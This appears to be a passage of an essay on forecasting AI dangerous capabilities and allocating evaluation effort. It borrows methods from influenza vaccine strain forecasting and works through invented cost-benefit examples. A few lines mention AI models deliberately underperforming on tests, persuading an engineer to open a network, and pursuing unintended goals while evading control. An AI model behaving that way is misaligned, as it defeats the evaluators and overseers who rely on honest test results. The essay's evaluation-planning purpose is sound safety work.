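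That verdict depends on how one resolves the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025 and began to track these threats differently, so in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to rule the question ambiguous. Leaving it out improves the average Brier score to 0.14. A company's internal rating is a poor basis for a forecasting question, because the company can change the rating system before the question resolves.

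Epoch AI says the respondents' wrong forecast about these threats fits a study that found experts underestimating how much models help people, apparently the study by Williams and colleagues. But the experts in that study misjudged a test score, while the survey's respondents misjudged a company's decision, and neither result measured novices at work. The survey also doesn't generally support the idea that people overestimate practical effects, since respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion.

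### When developers forecast their own models

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must forecast the risk tiers their own models will reach, as well as set trigger points. Each developer sorts its risks into tiers and must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other developers. It must also explain its assumptions.

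In March 2026, the EU's AI Office discussed pooling developers' forecasts anonymously, possibly twice a year. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a July meeting with the signatories. On safety, it covers monitoring released models and clauses that might let a developer proceed because a competitor has deployed something unsafe. It reports no decision on pooled forecasts.

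Developers have information that outside forecasters lack, including their training plans and the scores of unreleased checkpoints. In early 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross its High threshold soon. The survey's median respondent had recently put the chance of a High rating that year at 30%. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI was right. But OpenAI itself decided when its models had crossed the threshold, so its forecast is less impressive than a correct prediction of something an outsider measured.

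A developer also has reasons to bias its forecast. It may give a late date to avoid questions from regulators about why its safeguards aren't ready, or to excuse slow preparation. If it is raising money, it may give an early date to seem close to a breakthrough. Scoring the forecasts won't remove these pressures, because a poor score hurts a company much less than a delayed launch. The developer can also make a forecast come true by holding back a model or redefining a tier.

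Anonymity would let a developer forecast an early date without attracting headlines or revealing its plans to competitors. But outsiders couldn't check which developers forecast well, and they might still guess who gave which answer because there are so few companies at the frontier. The AI Office could keep the names to itself, score each developer privately and publish only a combined forecast.

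The median would be a poor choice for that combined forecast. Suppose six developers put their chances of exceeding a certain tier within a year at 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80%. The median is 25%, but evaluators need a test ready for the first model that exceeds the tier. If the 80% estimate is sound, the chance that at least one developer will exceed it is 80% or more. The AI Office would help evaluators more by publishing the highest estimate, or at least the full set without names.

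Developers would also have to answer the same question, because each defines its own risk tiers and two companies could give very different dates while expecting identical progress. The AI Office could add questions about tests that outsiders run, such as AISI's simulated networks, and put them to independent forecasters too. If developers consistently gave later dates than the independent forecasters, they might know something the forecasters don't, or they might be deliberately giving late dates. Scores from several rounds would help to show which. Developers would have less reason to give a late date if an early one led evaluators to start building a test but didn't automatically bring new restrictions.

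## How influenza forecasting works and what carries over to AI

For more than a decade, researchers have published forecasts of which influenza viruses will spread, and have checked many of them against later seasons. AI evaluators could borrow some of the forecasting methods directly, but others work only because viruses compete for people to infect.

### From present shares to future shares

Most of these forecasts use a fitness model. A clade's fitness is the rate at which its infections grow. The forecaster multiplies each clade's present share of infections by a growth factor, then rescales the results to add up to 100%:

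future share ∝ present share × e^(fitness × time)

Suppose three clades have shares of 70%, 25% and 5%, and fitness of 0, 1 and 2 per year. Their growth factors over one year are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the shares by these factors gives 70, 68 and 37, and dividing each result by the total, 175, gives new shares of 40%, 39% and 21%.

| Clade | Fitness per year | Share now | After one year | After two years |
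|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70% | 40% | 13% |
| B | 1 | 25% | 39% | 35% |
| C | 2 | 5% | 21% | 52% |

Clade B's share grows in the first year and shrinks in the second, although its fitness stays the same. A clade's growth depends on its fitness relative to the average of all the viruses in circulation, as Meijers, Ruchnewitz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution*. As C spreads, it raises that average above B's fitness, and B's share starts to shrink. Adding the same amount to every clade's fitness would leave all the shares unchanged.

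Small clades are the hardest to forecast. If C's fitness were 3 instead of 2, it would reach 42% after a year, twice the share in the table. Huddleston and Bedford found that their model sometimes badly underestimated small clades that went on to grow. Even for large clades, its 12-month forecasts were occasionally wrong by 78 percentage points in either direction. Huddleston and Bedford recommend giving decision-makers a range as well as a single figure.

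The formula can't forecast a clade that doesn't exist yet, because zero multiplied by any growth factor is still zero. CDC identified subclade K four months after WHO had chosen the strains for 2025–26, so a fitness model run when WHO met probably couldn't have included K. Meijers and colleagues say these forecasts are useful for about a year ahead and attribute the limit to new variants. They are more hopeful about predicting what traits a successful variant will have. If many people have antibodies against the same viruses, a mutation that avoids those antibodies will help a virus more than most other mutations.

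### How researchers estimate fitness

Researchers have to infer fitness from evidence available before the forecast begins, such as the shape of the viruses' family tree. A virus that spreads quickly leaves many descendants in a short time, so its part of the tree has many recent branches. *Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees* (Neher, Russell and Shraiman, 2014) ranked viruses by this branching, without using any facts specific to influenza.

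Mutations provide more evidence. In 2014, Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a model that treats mutations at sites where antibodies bind as helpful to the virus and most others as slightly harmful. According to *The effects of a deleterious mutation load*, the model was 93% accurate in predicting which clades would grow and 76% accurate in predicting which would decline. Neher and colleagues did about as well using only branching, and the two methods usually gave similar answers each year.

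Researchers can also use antibody tests, which Meijers and colleagues combine with estimates of how many people have had each kind of infection or vaccination. The more people have antibodies that recognise a clade, the lower its estimated fitness.

### Forecasts for years the models had not seen

Huddleston, Barnes and colleagues compared these kinds of evidence in a backtest, reported in *Integrating genotypes and phenotypes improves long-term forecasts of seasonal influenza A/H3N2 evolution* (2020). They developed their models on H3N2 viruses collected between 1990 and 2015, testing one-year forecasts from 23 dates. They then fixed the settings and made forecasts from eight dates in held-back data up to 2019. Their baseline was a no-change forecast, which assumes that next year's viruses will be the same as today's.

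The table gives the average distance, in amino acids, between the predicted viruses and those that circulated a year later.

| Evidence used | Development years | Held-back years | Beat no change in held-back years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no change) | 6.40 | 6.82 | |
| Branching | 5.68 | 8.40 | 2 of 8 |
| Branching and harmful mutations | 5.44 | 7.70 | 4 of 8 |
| Antibody tests | 6.01 | 6.21 | 7 of 8 |
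| Antibody tests and harmful mutations | 5.82 | 5.97 | 6 of 8 |

The model that did best in the development years did worse than no forecast in the held-back years. Much of the error came from a clade called A2/re, which grew from less than 15% of viruses to more than half in the year to April 2018. Its branching suggested that it would keep growing, but antibody tests showed no sign that it was escaping immunity. It was extinct by October 2019. Huddleston and colleagues can't rule out that they had also fitted the branching model too closely to the earlier years.

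Huddleston and colleagues found a more subtle error in models that count mutations at 49 sites where antibodies were thought to bind. Earlier researchers had picked those sites by looking back at which mutations succeeded between 1968 and 2005. A model using them forecast well for dates in that period and poorly afterwards. They call this error "borrowing from the future", because a forecaster in 1995 could not have known the full list of sites.

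The antibody-based model still beat a forecast of no change, but only by 0.85 amino acids, about a quarter of the change expected in a year. It correctly predicted growth for 52% of the clades that grew and decline for 58% of those that declined, not much better than chance. Łuksza and Lässig reported far higher figures, but for different years and clades, so the comparison is rough.

Huddleston and colleagues then compared their models' picks with WHO's in 12 seasons when WHO had changed the H3N2 strain. The antibody-based model's pick was at least as close as WHO's to the following year's viruses in 11 of those seasons, and was 2.33 amino acids closer on average over all 12. Nearly all of that improvement was possible without forecasting. The no-change pick, which is the virus nearest the centre of those already circulating, was closer than WHO's in all 12 seasons, by an average of 2.19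 amino acids.

The comparison favored the models, so it isn't good evidence that WHO chooses badly. WHO needs a virus that manufacturers can grow, while the models could pick any sequenced virus. WHO also cares more about how antibodies respond than about the number of mutations. The models used each sequence from the day a patient gave the sample, but in practice sequences took about three months to become public.

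Timing is especially hard to predict. In *Gnarled-Trunk Evolutionary Model of Influenza A Virus Hemagglutinin*, Ito, Igarashi and colleagues (2011) tried to predict the next year's mutations in the main H3N2 lineage. In a backtest covering 12 years, they made 73 predictions, which included 33 of the 47 mutations that occurred. Several of the other predicted mutations appeared two or three years later. All 16 predictions for the last three years of the test were wrong.

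### Choosing a strain by computer

More recent systems also recommend a particular vaccine virus. *Predictive evolutionary modelling for influenza virus by site-based dynamics of mutations* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes one called beth-1, which tracks each position in the virus's proteins separately instead of treating a clade as a unit. For each mutation that is becoming more common, beth-1 estimates how fast it is spreading and whether it will overtake the alternatives by the next season. It then combines the mutations predicted to do so into a hypothetical virus and looks for the real virus that most resembles it.

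Lou and colleagues ran a backtest on 17 H3N2 seasons, using data up to February to choose a strain for the following winter. Beth-1's picks differed from the hemagglutinin of circulating viruses by 7.5 amino acids on average, compared with 9.5 for the branching method's picks and 11.7 for WHO's. Beth-1's picks were also a closer match than WHO's in a test on seven H1N1 seasons.

They also sent WHO real forecasts before its meetings for the 2020–21, 2021–22 and 2022–23 northern seasons. These are more convincing because nobody could adjust them afterwards. At the sites where antibodies bind, beth-1's picks matched the circulating viruses as well as WHO's or better. The biggest difference was for H3N2 in 2021–22, when beth-1's pick was 4.2 amino acids from the circulating viruses and WHO's was 10.8.

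However, Lou and colleagues did not compare beth-1 with a no-change pick. Since such a pick beat WHO's strain every time in Huddleston and colleagues' study, beating WHO doesn't show how much of beth-1's success comes from forecasting. Some of the team belong to Beth Bioinformatics, a company with an interest in the result. Genetic distance is also an imperfect measure of protection. In mice, beth-1's strains for 2019–20 produced more neutralising antibodies against H1N1 than the official vaccine strains, but only comparable amounts against H3N2.

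*Influenza vaccine strain selection with an AI-based evolutionary and antigenicity model* (Shi, Barzilay and colleagues, 2025) describes VaxSeer, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that is aimed more directly at protection. One part uses a language model trained on protein sequences to predict how common each virus will become. Another predicts how well antibodies produced by each candidate vaccine would block each virus in the standard red-blood-cell test. VaxSeer combines these predictions into a coverage score that gives more weight to the viruses predicted to be common.

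In a backtest covering ten seasons, VaxSeer's choice for H3N2 scored better than WHO's in nine, as Gordon reports in *MIT researchers develop AI tool to improve flu vaccine strain selection*. For H1N1, it scored better or equally well in six. If the two were equally good and never tied, VaxSeer would win at least nine seasons out of ten about 1% of the time, and at least six about 38% of the time. Chance could therefore easily explain the H1N1 result but not the H3N2 result. The paper's claim that VaxSeer "consistently" finds better matches is too strong for H1N1.

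Shi and colleagues scored both sides with laboratory results because nobody can measure the effectiveness of a vaccine that was never given. They found that VaxSeer's predicted scores correlated strongly with the measured effectiveness of real vaccines. That is encouraging, but the red-blood-cell test is a proxy, and subclade K showed how far ferret results can differ from protection in people.

### Testing many people's antibodies at once

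Jesse Bloom's laboratory at Fred Hutch, a research centre in Seattle, has concentrated on measuring people's current immunity more accurately. Its method makes it practical to test blood from many people against many viruses. The researchers give each virus a genetic barcode, mix more than 100 viruses together and add diluted serum. They let the mixture infect cells, then count the barcodes to see which viruses the antibodies failed to stop.

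For WHO's September 2025 meeting, Kikawa and colleagues tested 188 human serum samples against 140 viruses, producing 26,148 measurements. According to Fred Hutch's *A new high-throughput method for flu vaccine strain selection*, antibodies recognised most current H3N2 viruses about as well as the latest vaccine strain, but a few small groups of viruses were much harder to neutralise. Results for H1N1 varied less.

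The best evidence that these measurements help with forecasting comes from 2023. *High-throughput neutralization measurements correlate strongly with evolutionary success of human influenza strains* (Kikawa, Loes and colleagues, 2026) compared people's antibody titres with how H3N2 strains spread that year. The strains that spread most tended to be those against which a large share of people had low titres. This result is promising, but it covers a single year and is only a correlation with spread. It doesn't show that a vaccine chosen this way would have protected people better than WHO's.

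WHO's experts used the 2025 measurements to support updating part of the Southern Hemisphere vaccine, though Fred Hutch doesn't say which part. The better measurements helped the experts understand the viruses they had, but by early 2026 newer subclades had overtaken both of that vaccine's influenza A strains.

The method also requires choosing in advance which viruses to test. Kikawa and colleagues selected theirs in May for a meeting in September. Designing the set, making the viruses and testing them took about four and a half months, compared with about five for conventional methods. The method was therefore only slightly faster, and its main advantage was how much they could measure.

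### Competition and growth in AI

AI evaluators can't treat capabilities as competing for shares, the way fitness models treat clades. One clade's gain is another's loss, but an AI model can get better at hacking and biology at the same time. Suppose its scores on two tests rise from 20% and 30% to 40% and 60%. Both scores have doubled, but their shares of the total are still 40% and 60%, so a fitness model would show no change.

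AI capabilities compete to some extent, because a developer that puts more of its computing power into programming has less for other subjects. But models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so this competition is probably much weaker than that between viruses.

Growth rates carry over to AI only for abilities that evaluators can already measure. If a clade starts at 5% and its odds against all the others multiply by 7.39 in a year, it reaches 28%. Benchmark forecasts use an S-shaped curve of the same form, so a score that starts at 5% and improves at the same rate also reaches 28%. However, the clade slows down because it is replacing its rivals, while the score slows down because the model is running out of questions to get right.

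When no model has yet shown an ability, evaluators have no starting value to extrapolate from, just as planners had none for subclade K. Evaluators can sometimes get one by giving the model hints or counting partial successes, but a growth formula can't provide it.

Even when growth is measurable, a rough estimate of it can mislead. *Early prediction of antigenic transitions for influenza A/H3N2* tested early warnings that a new group of viruses would become dominant. When the warnings were based on true growth rates, 81% were correct. Warnings based on a simple measure of how much a group's share had changed identified more of the groups that became dominant, but only 67% were correct. As with precursor tests, whether identifying more of these groups justifies the extra false warnings depends on how burdensome it is to respond to a warning.

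The failure of the branching model is a reason to ask why a score is growing. For influenza, antibody tests helped explain the growth. For AI, evaluators can ask whether a developer has started training on similar tasks or whether better tools explain the rise. A fast-rising AI ability is unlikely to disappear as A2/re did, because developers seldom discard skills they want. But the cause still matters for the forecast, because the ability may stop rising once the new training has had most of its effect.

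Another useful idea from Beth-1 is to track the parts of an ability separately. Helpful mutations can appear in several clades before one virus has them all. Similarly, one model might be good at finding a way into a network while another is better at avoiding detection. If evaluators record each step of an attack, they can see when every step can be done by some model, even if no model can complete the attack. They would still have to test whole attacks, because small chances of failure at each step add up.

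Lou and colleagues also found that successful H3N2 mutations became influential a median of about 17 months after they first appeared. That is longer than the year planners need, which helps explain why forecasting works. AI evaluators could similarly measure the time from a model's first occasional success at a task to reliable success. If this usually took four months, a first success would come too late to start a test that takes a year.

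### Methods that evaluators can use directly

Backtests carry over well to AI, provided that forecasters use only what they could have known at the time, which is hard to ensure. Meijers and colleagues warn that even drawing a family tree from the full data set can leak later information into an earlier forecast. Someone backtesting an AI forecast from 2024 could make the same mistake by including only the benchmarks that people still use in 2026. An index of general ability could also leak information if its weights depended on models released after the forecast date.

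Evaluators should also hold back data on the most recent AI models while they choose a forecasting method. Huddleston and colleagues held back their last four years of data, and would otherwise have recommended the branching model. Holding back data is hard when there is so little of it, but a method chosen because it fits every past model has not been tested on new ones.

A no-change baseline is just as easy to adopt. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages in Binksmith and colleagues' survey, described earlier, a no-change forecast would have missed the scores at the end of 2025 by an average of 40 percentage points. The median forecasts missed by 10, so respondents clearly had useful information about how scores would change.

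In a field that moves this fast, however, a forecast of no change is too easy to beat. A better baseline extends the existing trend. In *Sequence-structured fitness landscapes predict influenza evolution*, Rodríguez-Horta and Barton (2026) similarly compared their new model with a model of steady growth and one without natural selection, and it outperformed both. On the software and hacking benchmarks, the trend curve fitted by Pimpale and colleagues was slightly more accurate than the AI survey's median forecasts.

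Evaluators can also report errors separately for each forecast horizon. A method may be excellent three months ahead and useless 12 months ahead, and a team planning a slow test couldn't see this from an average over both. The report should include the largest errors too. A typical miss of 12 points may be tolerable, but a team deciding whether to prepare for a severe danger needs to know that misses of 78 points have happened.

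Planners may not need an accurate forecast to make a good choice. The no-change method predicted clade shares poorly, but in seven of the eight held-back forecasts it picked a virus among the best 5% available. Evaluators could rely less on accurate forecasts by building tests that stay informative over a wide range of ability. A network attack with 32 scored steps can be useful whether the next model completes 10 or 25 of them, while a single pass-or-fail task is useful only if the forecast is about right.

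### Measuring help to people

Human antibody tests are closely analogous to trials that measure how much an AI model helps people. Both bring researchers closer to the outcome they care about by testing people with realistic experience and resources.

Meijers and colleagues give a formula that makes the role of existing protection explicit:

vaccine effectiveness = protection added by the vaccine ÷ (1 − existing protection)

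Suppose a vaccine would give 60% protection to someone without immunity. Half the population has no immunity, and the other half already has 50% protection. If each person ends up with whichever protection is stronger, the vaccine adds 60 percentage points for the first half and 10 for the second, or 35 on average. Existing protection averages 25%, which leaves 75% of the risk, so the vaccine's effectiveness is 35 ÷ 75, or 47%.

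The same reasoning applies to an AI model. If anyone using the model can complete a laboratory task 60% of the time, it adds 60 percentage points for a person who would otherwise always fail but only 10 for one who already succeeds half the time. Evaluators can't tell from the 60% score alone how much the model helps, so they also have to measure how often people succeed without it.

Capability evaluations have to test the danger people will face. *High-throughput sequencing-based neutralization assay reveals how repeated vaccinations impact titers* cites a study in which antibody levels against the virus then in circulation predicted protection, while levels against the vaccine strain did not. Similarly, a trial of one laboratory procedure could be uninformative about another that requires different skills.

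Human trials are much harder to scale up than antibody tests. Bloom's laboratory could use blood left over from routine hospital care, and one sample is enough to test many viruses. A novice in a laboratory trial may need weeks to attempt a few procedures, and learns along the way. Developers could use their records of how people use their models to see where beginners get stuck, if they can protect users' privacy. But these records have no control group and rarely show what happened after the conversation ended, so they can help in designing a trial but can't replace one.

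### Vaccine mismatches and failed evaluations

Each main cause of a poor vaccine match has a counterpart in AI evaluation. The third AI example is invented, and the others are cases described earlier.

| What went wrong with the vaccine | Season | Corresponding evaluation failure | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners knew about the virus but had no version that manufacturers could grow | 2003–04 | Evaluators expect an ability but have no usable test | METR expected stronger models but had too few long tasks to measure Claude Mythos Preview precisely |
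| A new variant spread after the choice | 2014–15 and 2025–26 | Models gain an ability after evaluators have committed their staff | Within about a year, models went from failing on basic ciphers to finding an attack on HAWK |
| Planners chose the wrong one of several known clades | 2019–20 | Evaluators test one route to harm while models advance on another | A network test misses a model that persuades an engineer to open the way |
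| Growing the virus in eggs changed it | 2016–17 and 2017–18 | Building the test distorts the ability | Maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified |
| Ferret tests gave a misleading picture of protection in people | 2025–26 | A score gives a misleading picture of practical help | o3 matched the best virology team, but AI did not measurably raise novices' success in the laboratory |

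Better forecasts of known clades would have helped directly only in 2019–20. In the other seasons, the planners already knew about the virus, the variant had yet to emerge, or the problem was in production or testing. If AI evaluations fail in similar proportions, evaluators would gain more from building and checking tests well than from hiring better forecasters. Five kinds of failure are too few to establish those proportions, but they are a good reason not to assume that every missed danger results from a bad forecast.

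### Where the comparison is weakest

AI developers choose what to train their models to do, whereas nobody chooses which mutations an influenza virus will acquire. A company can start training a model heavily on hacking tomorrow and make last month's trend obsolete. This makes AI harder for outsiders to forecast, but evaluators inside the company can ask about the next training run before it starts, which gives them information that no vaccine planner has. Developers don't choose every ability, though. Anthropic and OpenAI discovered their models' latest cryptographic attacks by testing the models.

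Evaluation tasks can also leak into training data, so a model may score well because it has seen the answers. A developer may also train on similar tasks to raise the model's score. A virus can't learn the answers to a laboratory test or deliberately underperform on it, as an AI model might.

One reply is that vaccine planners also affect what they are trying to predict. In Meijers and colleagues' model, vaccination adds to the immunity that determines each clade's fitness. A vaccine that works well against one clade makes it harder for that clade to spread and easier for competing clades.

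This is a fair reply, but the two effects differ. The vaccine changes which viruses spread by protecting people, as planners intended. A leaked test changes a model's score without necessarily changing the danger, so evaluators have to keep some tasks secret or collect new ones, as OpenAI did for Astra. A safeguard is the closer counterpart to vaccination, because criminals may switch to another route to harm when a developer blocks one. Evaluators should include that response in their forecasts.

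The shortage of comparable past cases is a more serious problem. Influenza returns every year, and its hemagglutinin has changed at a fairly steady rate for decades. AI training methods have changed so much that results from 2022 may be of little use for predicting what models can do in 2027. Evaluators can collect more data by scoring many abilities in each model, but one general improvement may raise all the scores, in which case forty scores from one model are far less informative than data from forty influenza seasons.

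Influenza forecasters don't have much data either. Huddleston and colleagues had only eight held-back dates for testing, six months apart, so their one-year forecasts overlapped. They warn that complicated models are especially likely to fit chance patterns in past data. AI forecasters have a shorter and less regular record, which gives them even more reason to prefer simple methods and wide ranges.

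A wrong choice may also have worse consequences for AI evaluators than for flu forecasters. The vaccine still gave useful protection in 2025–26, because antibodies against one influenza virus often recognise its relatives. A test for one AI ability can warn about another only when the two are closely related. A test of software exploits may give some warning about attacks on company networks, but it would have given little warning that a model could break a cipher.

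## Choosing the set of evaluations and scoring the choice

Evaluators need several tests, but they seldom have the staff to build one for every dangerous capability on their list. They can estimate how much harm each test would help prevent, then look for the combination that would help prevent the most harm among those the team can finish in time.

### Estimating what a test is worth

A simple rule for one test is:

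value = chance the capability arrives × chance the test detects it × harm avoided by acting

The developer can estimate the chance of arrival from trends and expert forecasts. The chance of detection is the share of dangerous models that the test would flag. The harm avoided is the harm the developer would prevent by responding to a positive result, which may be much less than the harm the capability could cause. Suppose a positive result from a laboratory trial would lead to safeguards that avoid 100 units of harm, but the developer's existing safeguards already avoid 80. The harm avoided because of the trial is then only 20 units. By this rule, even an accurate test has no value if no result would change what the developer does.

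The chance of detection is hard to reduce to one figure. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single metric captures how informative an evaluation is. It suggests asking whether the evaluation reflects real conditions, detects small changes in ability, relates to a particular route to harm and follows good measurement practice. A team can still use a figure such as 80%, but it should be able to justify that figure using these criteria.

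They also compare three tests of finding and exploiting software flaws. HonestCyberEval shows the model the code that contains a planted flaw. It is cheap to run, but its results are informative mainly when the model fails. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to be the most expensive. None is redundant, because each is the cheapest way to get some level of information. A team comparing candidate evaluations should therefore list different versions of a hacking test separately, each with its own cost and detection rate.

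### An invented example

Suppose a team has 10 team-months available, where a team-month is one month's work by a small group. Every figure in the table is invented, and the harm is on an arbitrary scale.

| Test | Chance of arrival | Chance of detection | Harm avoided | Value | Team-months | Months to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber range (simulated network) | 0.7 | 0.8 | 40 | 22.4 | 4 | 4 |
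| Laboratory trial | 0.3 | 0.7 | 100 | 21 | 6 | 8 |
| AI research | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Persuasion | 0.5 | 0.8 | 15 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Open-ended search | 0.2 | 0.3 | 80 | 4.8 | 3 | 1 |

If the team chooses six months before it needs the tests, it has no time for the laboratory trial. The best set is then the cyber range and the AI research test, which are worth 40.4 and take nine team-months. If it chooses nine months ahead, the best set is the cyber range and the laboratory trial, which are worth 43.4 and take all ten team-months.

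The team has to compare whole sets. The AI research test is worth slightly more per team-month than the trial (3.6 against 3.5), so someone who picked tests by value per team-month would take the cyber range, then the AI research test, and miss the better combination. Five candidates make only 32 possible sets, and a spreadsheet can check them all.

Choosing three months earlier gains three points, or 6.9% of the larger set's value. But an earlier forecast is usually worse, so the team might build the cyber range around a kind of attack that turns out not to matter. If the earlier forecast reduces the set's value by more than 6.9%, the team would do better to wait.

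The example also treats staff as interchangeable, which they aren't. A biologist who can run a laboratory trial probably can't build a simulated network, so a real team may have several small budgets and fewer possible sets of evaluations.

### When the figures are guesses

Small changes in the estimates would remove the trial from the set. The AI research test would replace it if the trial's chance of arrival were 25% instead of 30%, or if the harm avoided were 85 instead of 100. Nobody can estimate such harms to within 15%. The two expert panels described earlier differed by a factor of five in their median estimates of the annual risk of an epidemic.

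Evaluators can use a test from *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026), which addresses the related problem of assigning AI models to jobs within a budget. The paper calls a choice settled if no other choice within the budget would be better under any plausible set of estimates. If the choice isn't settled, the evaluators should investigate the uncertainties that could change it, then check again.

Suppose the harm avoided by the trial could be anywhere from 50 to 200. The trial is then worth between 10.5 and 42. At the low end the team should build the AI research test instead, and at the high end the trial is worth nearly twice as much as any other option. The cyber range belongs in the best set either way, so further argument about biological harm wouldn't affect that choice. The cyber range can wait, but the decision on the trial has to come first, and the team's figures don't settle whether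 to run it.

In that position I would not trust the three-point lead, and neither should the team.

The developer can instead ask which mistake would be harder to correct. If it skips the trial and the model gains biological ability, it will have nothing to replace the trial for most of a year. If it skips the AI research test, it can still start one four months later. That favours starting the trial, even if the two are worth about the same.

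### Committing to the slow test first

Nine months before training finishes, the team only has to start the trial. The cyber range takes four months to build, so the team can wait to commit its other four team-months. Suppose that three months later the chance of dangerous hacking ability has fallen to 0.2 and the chance of dangerous persuasion has risen to 0.9. The cyber range is then worth 6.4 points and the persuasion test 10.8, so switching to the persuasion test gains 4.4 points and uses two fewer team-months.

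The team can't count on such news. Suppose it thinks the news has a 25% chance of arriving. Its present estimate for hacking, 0.7, should equal the average of what it expects to believe later, so if the news doesn't arrive, the estimate should rise to about 0.87. By the same reasoning, the estimate for persuasion should fall to about 0.37. The table compares three plans on that basis.

| Plan | Value if the hacking estimate falls (25%) | Value if it rises (75%) | Average |
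|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the trial and the cyber range nine months ahead | 27.4 | 48.7 | 43.4 |
| Start the trial, then choose the rest six months ahead | 31.8 | 48.7 | 44.5 |
| Choose everything six months ahead | 33.6 | 45.7 | 42.7 |

Starting the trial and choosing the rest later is best on average, though only by about one point. Choosing everything late does best if the hacking estimate falls, because the team can then run the AI research test, the persuasion test and the search. If the estimate doesn't fall, which is more likely, choosing everything late does worse because the team has given up the trial.

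Evaluators can also run tests in stages. Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. Developers may still have to prepare the demanding tests in advance. *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a developer near a danger threshold can rely on easier tests only if the full test is ready or the developer is prepared to pause until it has run the full test.

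Evaluators can decide during testing how many trials to give each scenario. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) reports a method that used 6% of the full number of trials and found 86% of what a perfectly informed evaluator could have found with the same number. Spreading those trials evenly across scenarios found less than a third as much as the method did. The paper warns against calling a scenario safe when it has had few trials, because it remains unexamined.

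### Capabilities that arrive together

Adding up the values of two tests overstates their total when both values count the same prevented harm. For example, a worrying result on the cyber range might lead the developer to tighten its internal security, which would also limit what the model could do as an AI researcher. Hacking and AI research may well emerge together because both depend on programming, but that alone doesn't make it wrong to add up the values of their tests.

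Suppose this response would already avoid half of the harm that the AI research test is meant to avoid. That test then adds 9 points instead of 18, and the six-month set is worth 31.4. The cyber range, the persuasion test and the open-ended search would together be worth 33.2, so the team should build those instead. The better choice changes once the overlap exceeds 40%.

Correlation also makes it more likely that either all the tests turn out to be useful or none do. If hacking ability and AI research ability arrive independently, there is a 12% chance that neither arrives and both tests are useless. If the research ability never arrives without the hacking ability, that chance is 30%. A team that wants to be fairly sure of having at least one useful test should therefore choose capabilities from different fields.

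Some abilities are also more dangerous in combination. CSIS notes that capability and misalignment risks can converge when a model carries out much of a harmful operation to pursue goals its operators didn't intend, and gives the Hugging Face break-in as an early example. A table that lists hacking and evading control only in separate rows would understate that danger. The team could add a row for the combination and consider a test in which a model has both the means and a reason to misbehave.

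### The cost of false alarms

The rule so far counts only the benefit of detecting a real danger. To include false alarms, the team can subtract:

chance the capability is absent × false-alarm rate × cost of acting needlessly

There is a 0.7 chance that the model lacks the capability the laboratory trial tests for. If the trial has a false-alarm rate of 10%, and a false alarm leads the developer to withhold a useful biology model, a loss of 45 points, then false alarms lower the trial's expected score by 3.15 points. This erases its lead over the AI research test, assuming that test raises no false alarms. If the developer instead responds with a short follow-up study, a loss of 5 points, the expected score falls by only 0.35. The team should therefore agree on a response to each result before it compares the tests.

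### Keeping time for abilities nobody has listed

The best set never includes the open-ended search. Six months ahead, it would include the search only if the chance of an unlisted dangerous ability were above 50%, rather than the 20% in the table. But that 20% is the least reliable figure, because it is a forecast about something nobody has described.

There is some reason to think teams will set it too low. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that developers and users often discover unexpected capabilities after release. Mougan and colleagues noted in February 2026 that the three hacking tests they compared left out cryptanalysis. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced the cryptographic weaknesses described earlier. Experts had therefore noticed this gap, but somebody still needs time to build a test for it.

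Measure 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice to include open-ended testing in their evaluations. The testing is meant to find unexpected behaviours and the limits of what a model can do, but the measure doesn't specify how much of it is enough.

If a search discovers an ability, the team needs staff time in reserve to build a proper test for it. In the example, a reserve of one team-month doesn't lower the score six months ahead, because the best set leaves one team-month unused. Nine months ahead, it lowers the score by three points, because the team no longer has enough staff time for both the trial and the cyber range. A reserve of three team-months lowers the score by 12 points six months ahead and 15 points nine months ahead, not counting any benefit from using the reserve.

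A small reserve is therefore easier to justify than a large one. One team-month might cover collecting a fresh set of problems, as OpenAI did with recent software flaws, but not organising a laboratory trial. The team could set the reserve before applying the rule, so that it doesn't have to defend an invented probability each time. If nothing has turned up by an agreed date, the team can use the time to improve its existing tests.

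### What the formal model of testing adds

The rule gives each test a fixed chance of detecting a dangerous capability, but in the mathematical model by Bova and colleagues described earlier, that chance grows as an AI model moves further past a danger threshold. Late detection prevents less harm, so a team should decide how soon a test must detect a capability, then estimate the detection rate and the harm avoided at that point.

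Bova and colleagues also model what happens when harder tests are missing, using a danger scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. When the weaker of their two sets of tests is equally sensitive across the whole scale, it has just under a 10% chance of never detecting that the threshold has been crossed. If its sensitivity collapses above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests, that chance rises to 40%. With the same collapse, a set four times as sensitive below level 6 has only about a 10% chance of never detecting the crossing.

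If evaluators concentrate on the most severe dangers, they learn little about models below the threshold and detect the crossing about one unit later. They may also have no safeguards ready, because they saw no trend that would have prompted them to prepare.

A team that starts late needs to put in more resources over a shorter time to reach the same chance of detection. It also has fewer past results to judge how fast the danger is growing, so it is more likely to build tests at the wrong level. This strengthens the case for starting some tests early, even when the forecasts are poor.

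Bova and colleagues also simulate developers who cut spending on new tests as competition grows. The early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, but the error grows abruptly just past the threshold. A good record so far is therefore weak evidence that a set of tests will work on the next model.

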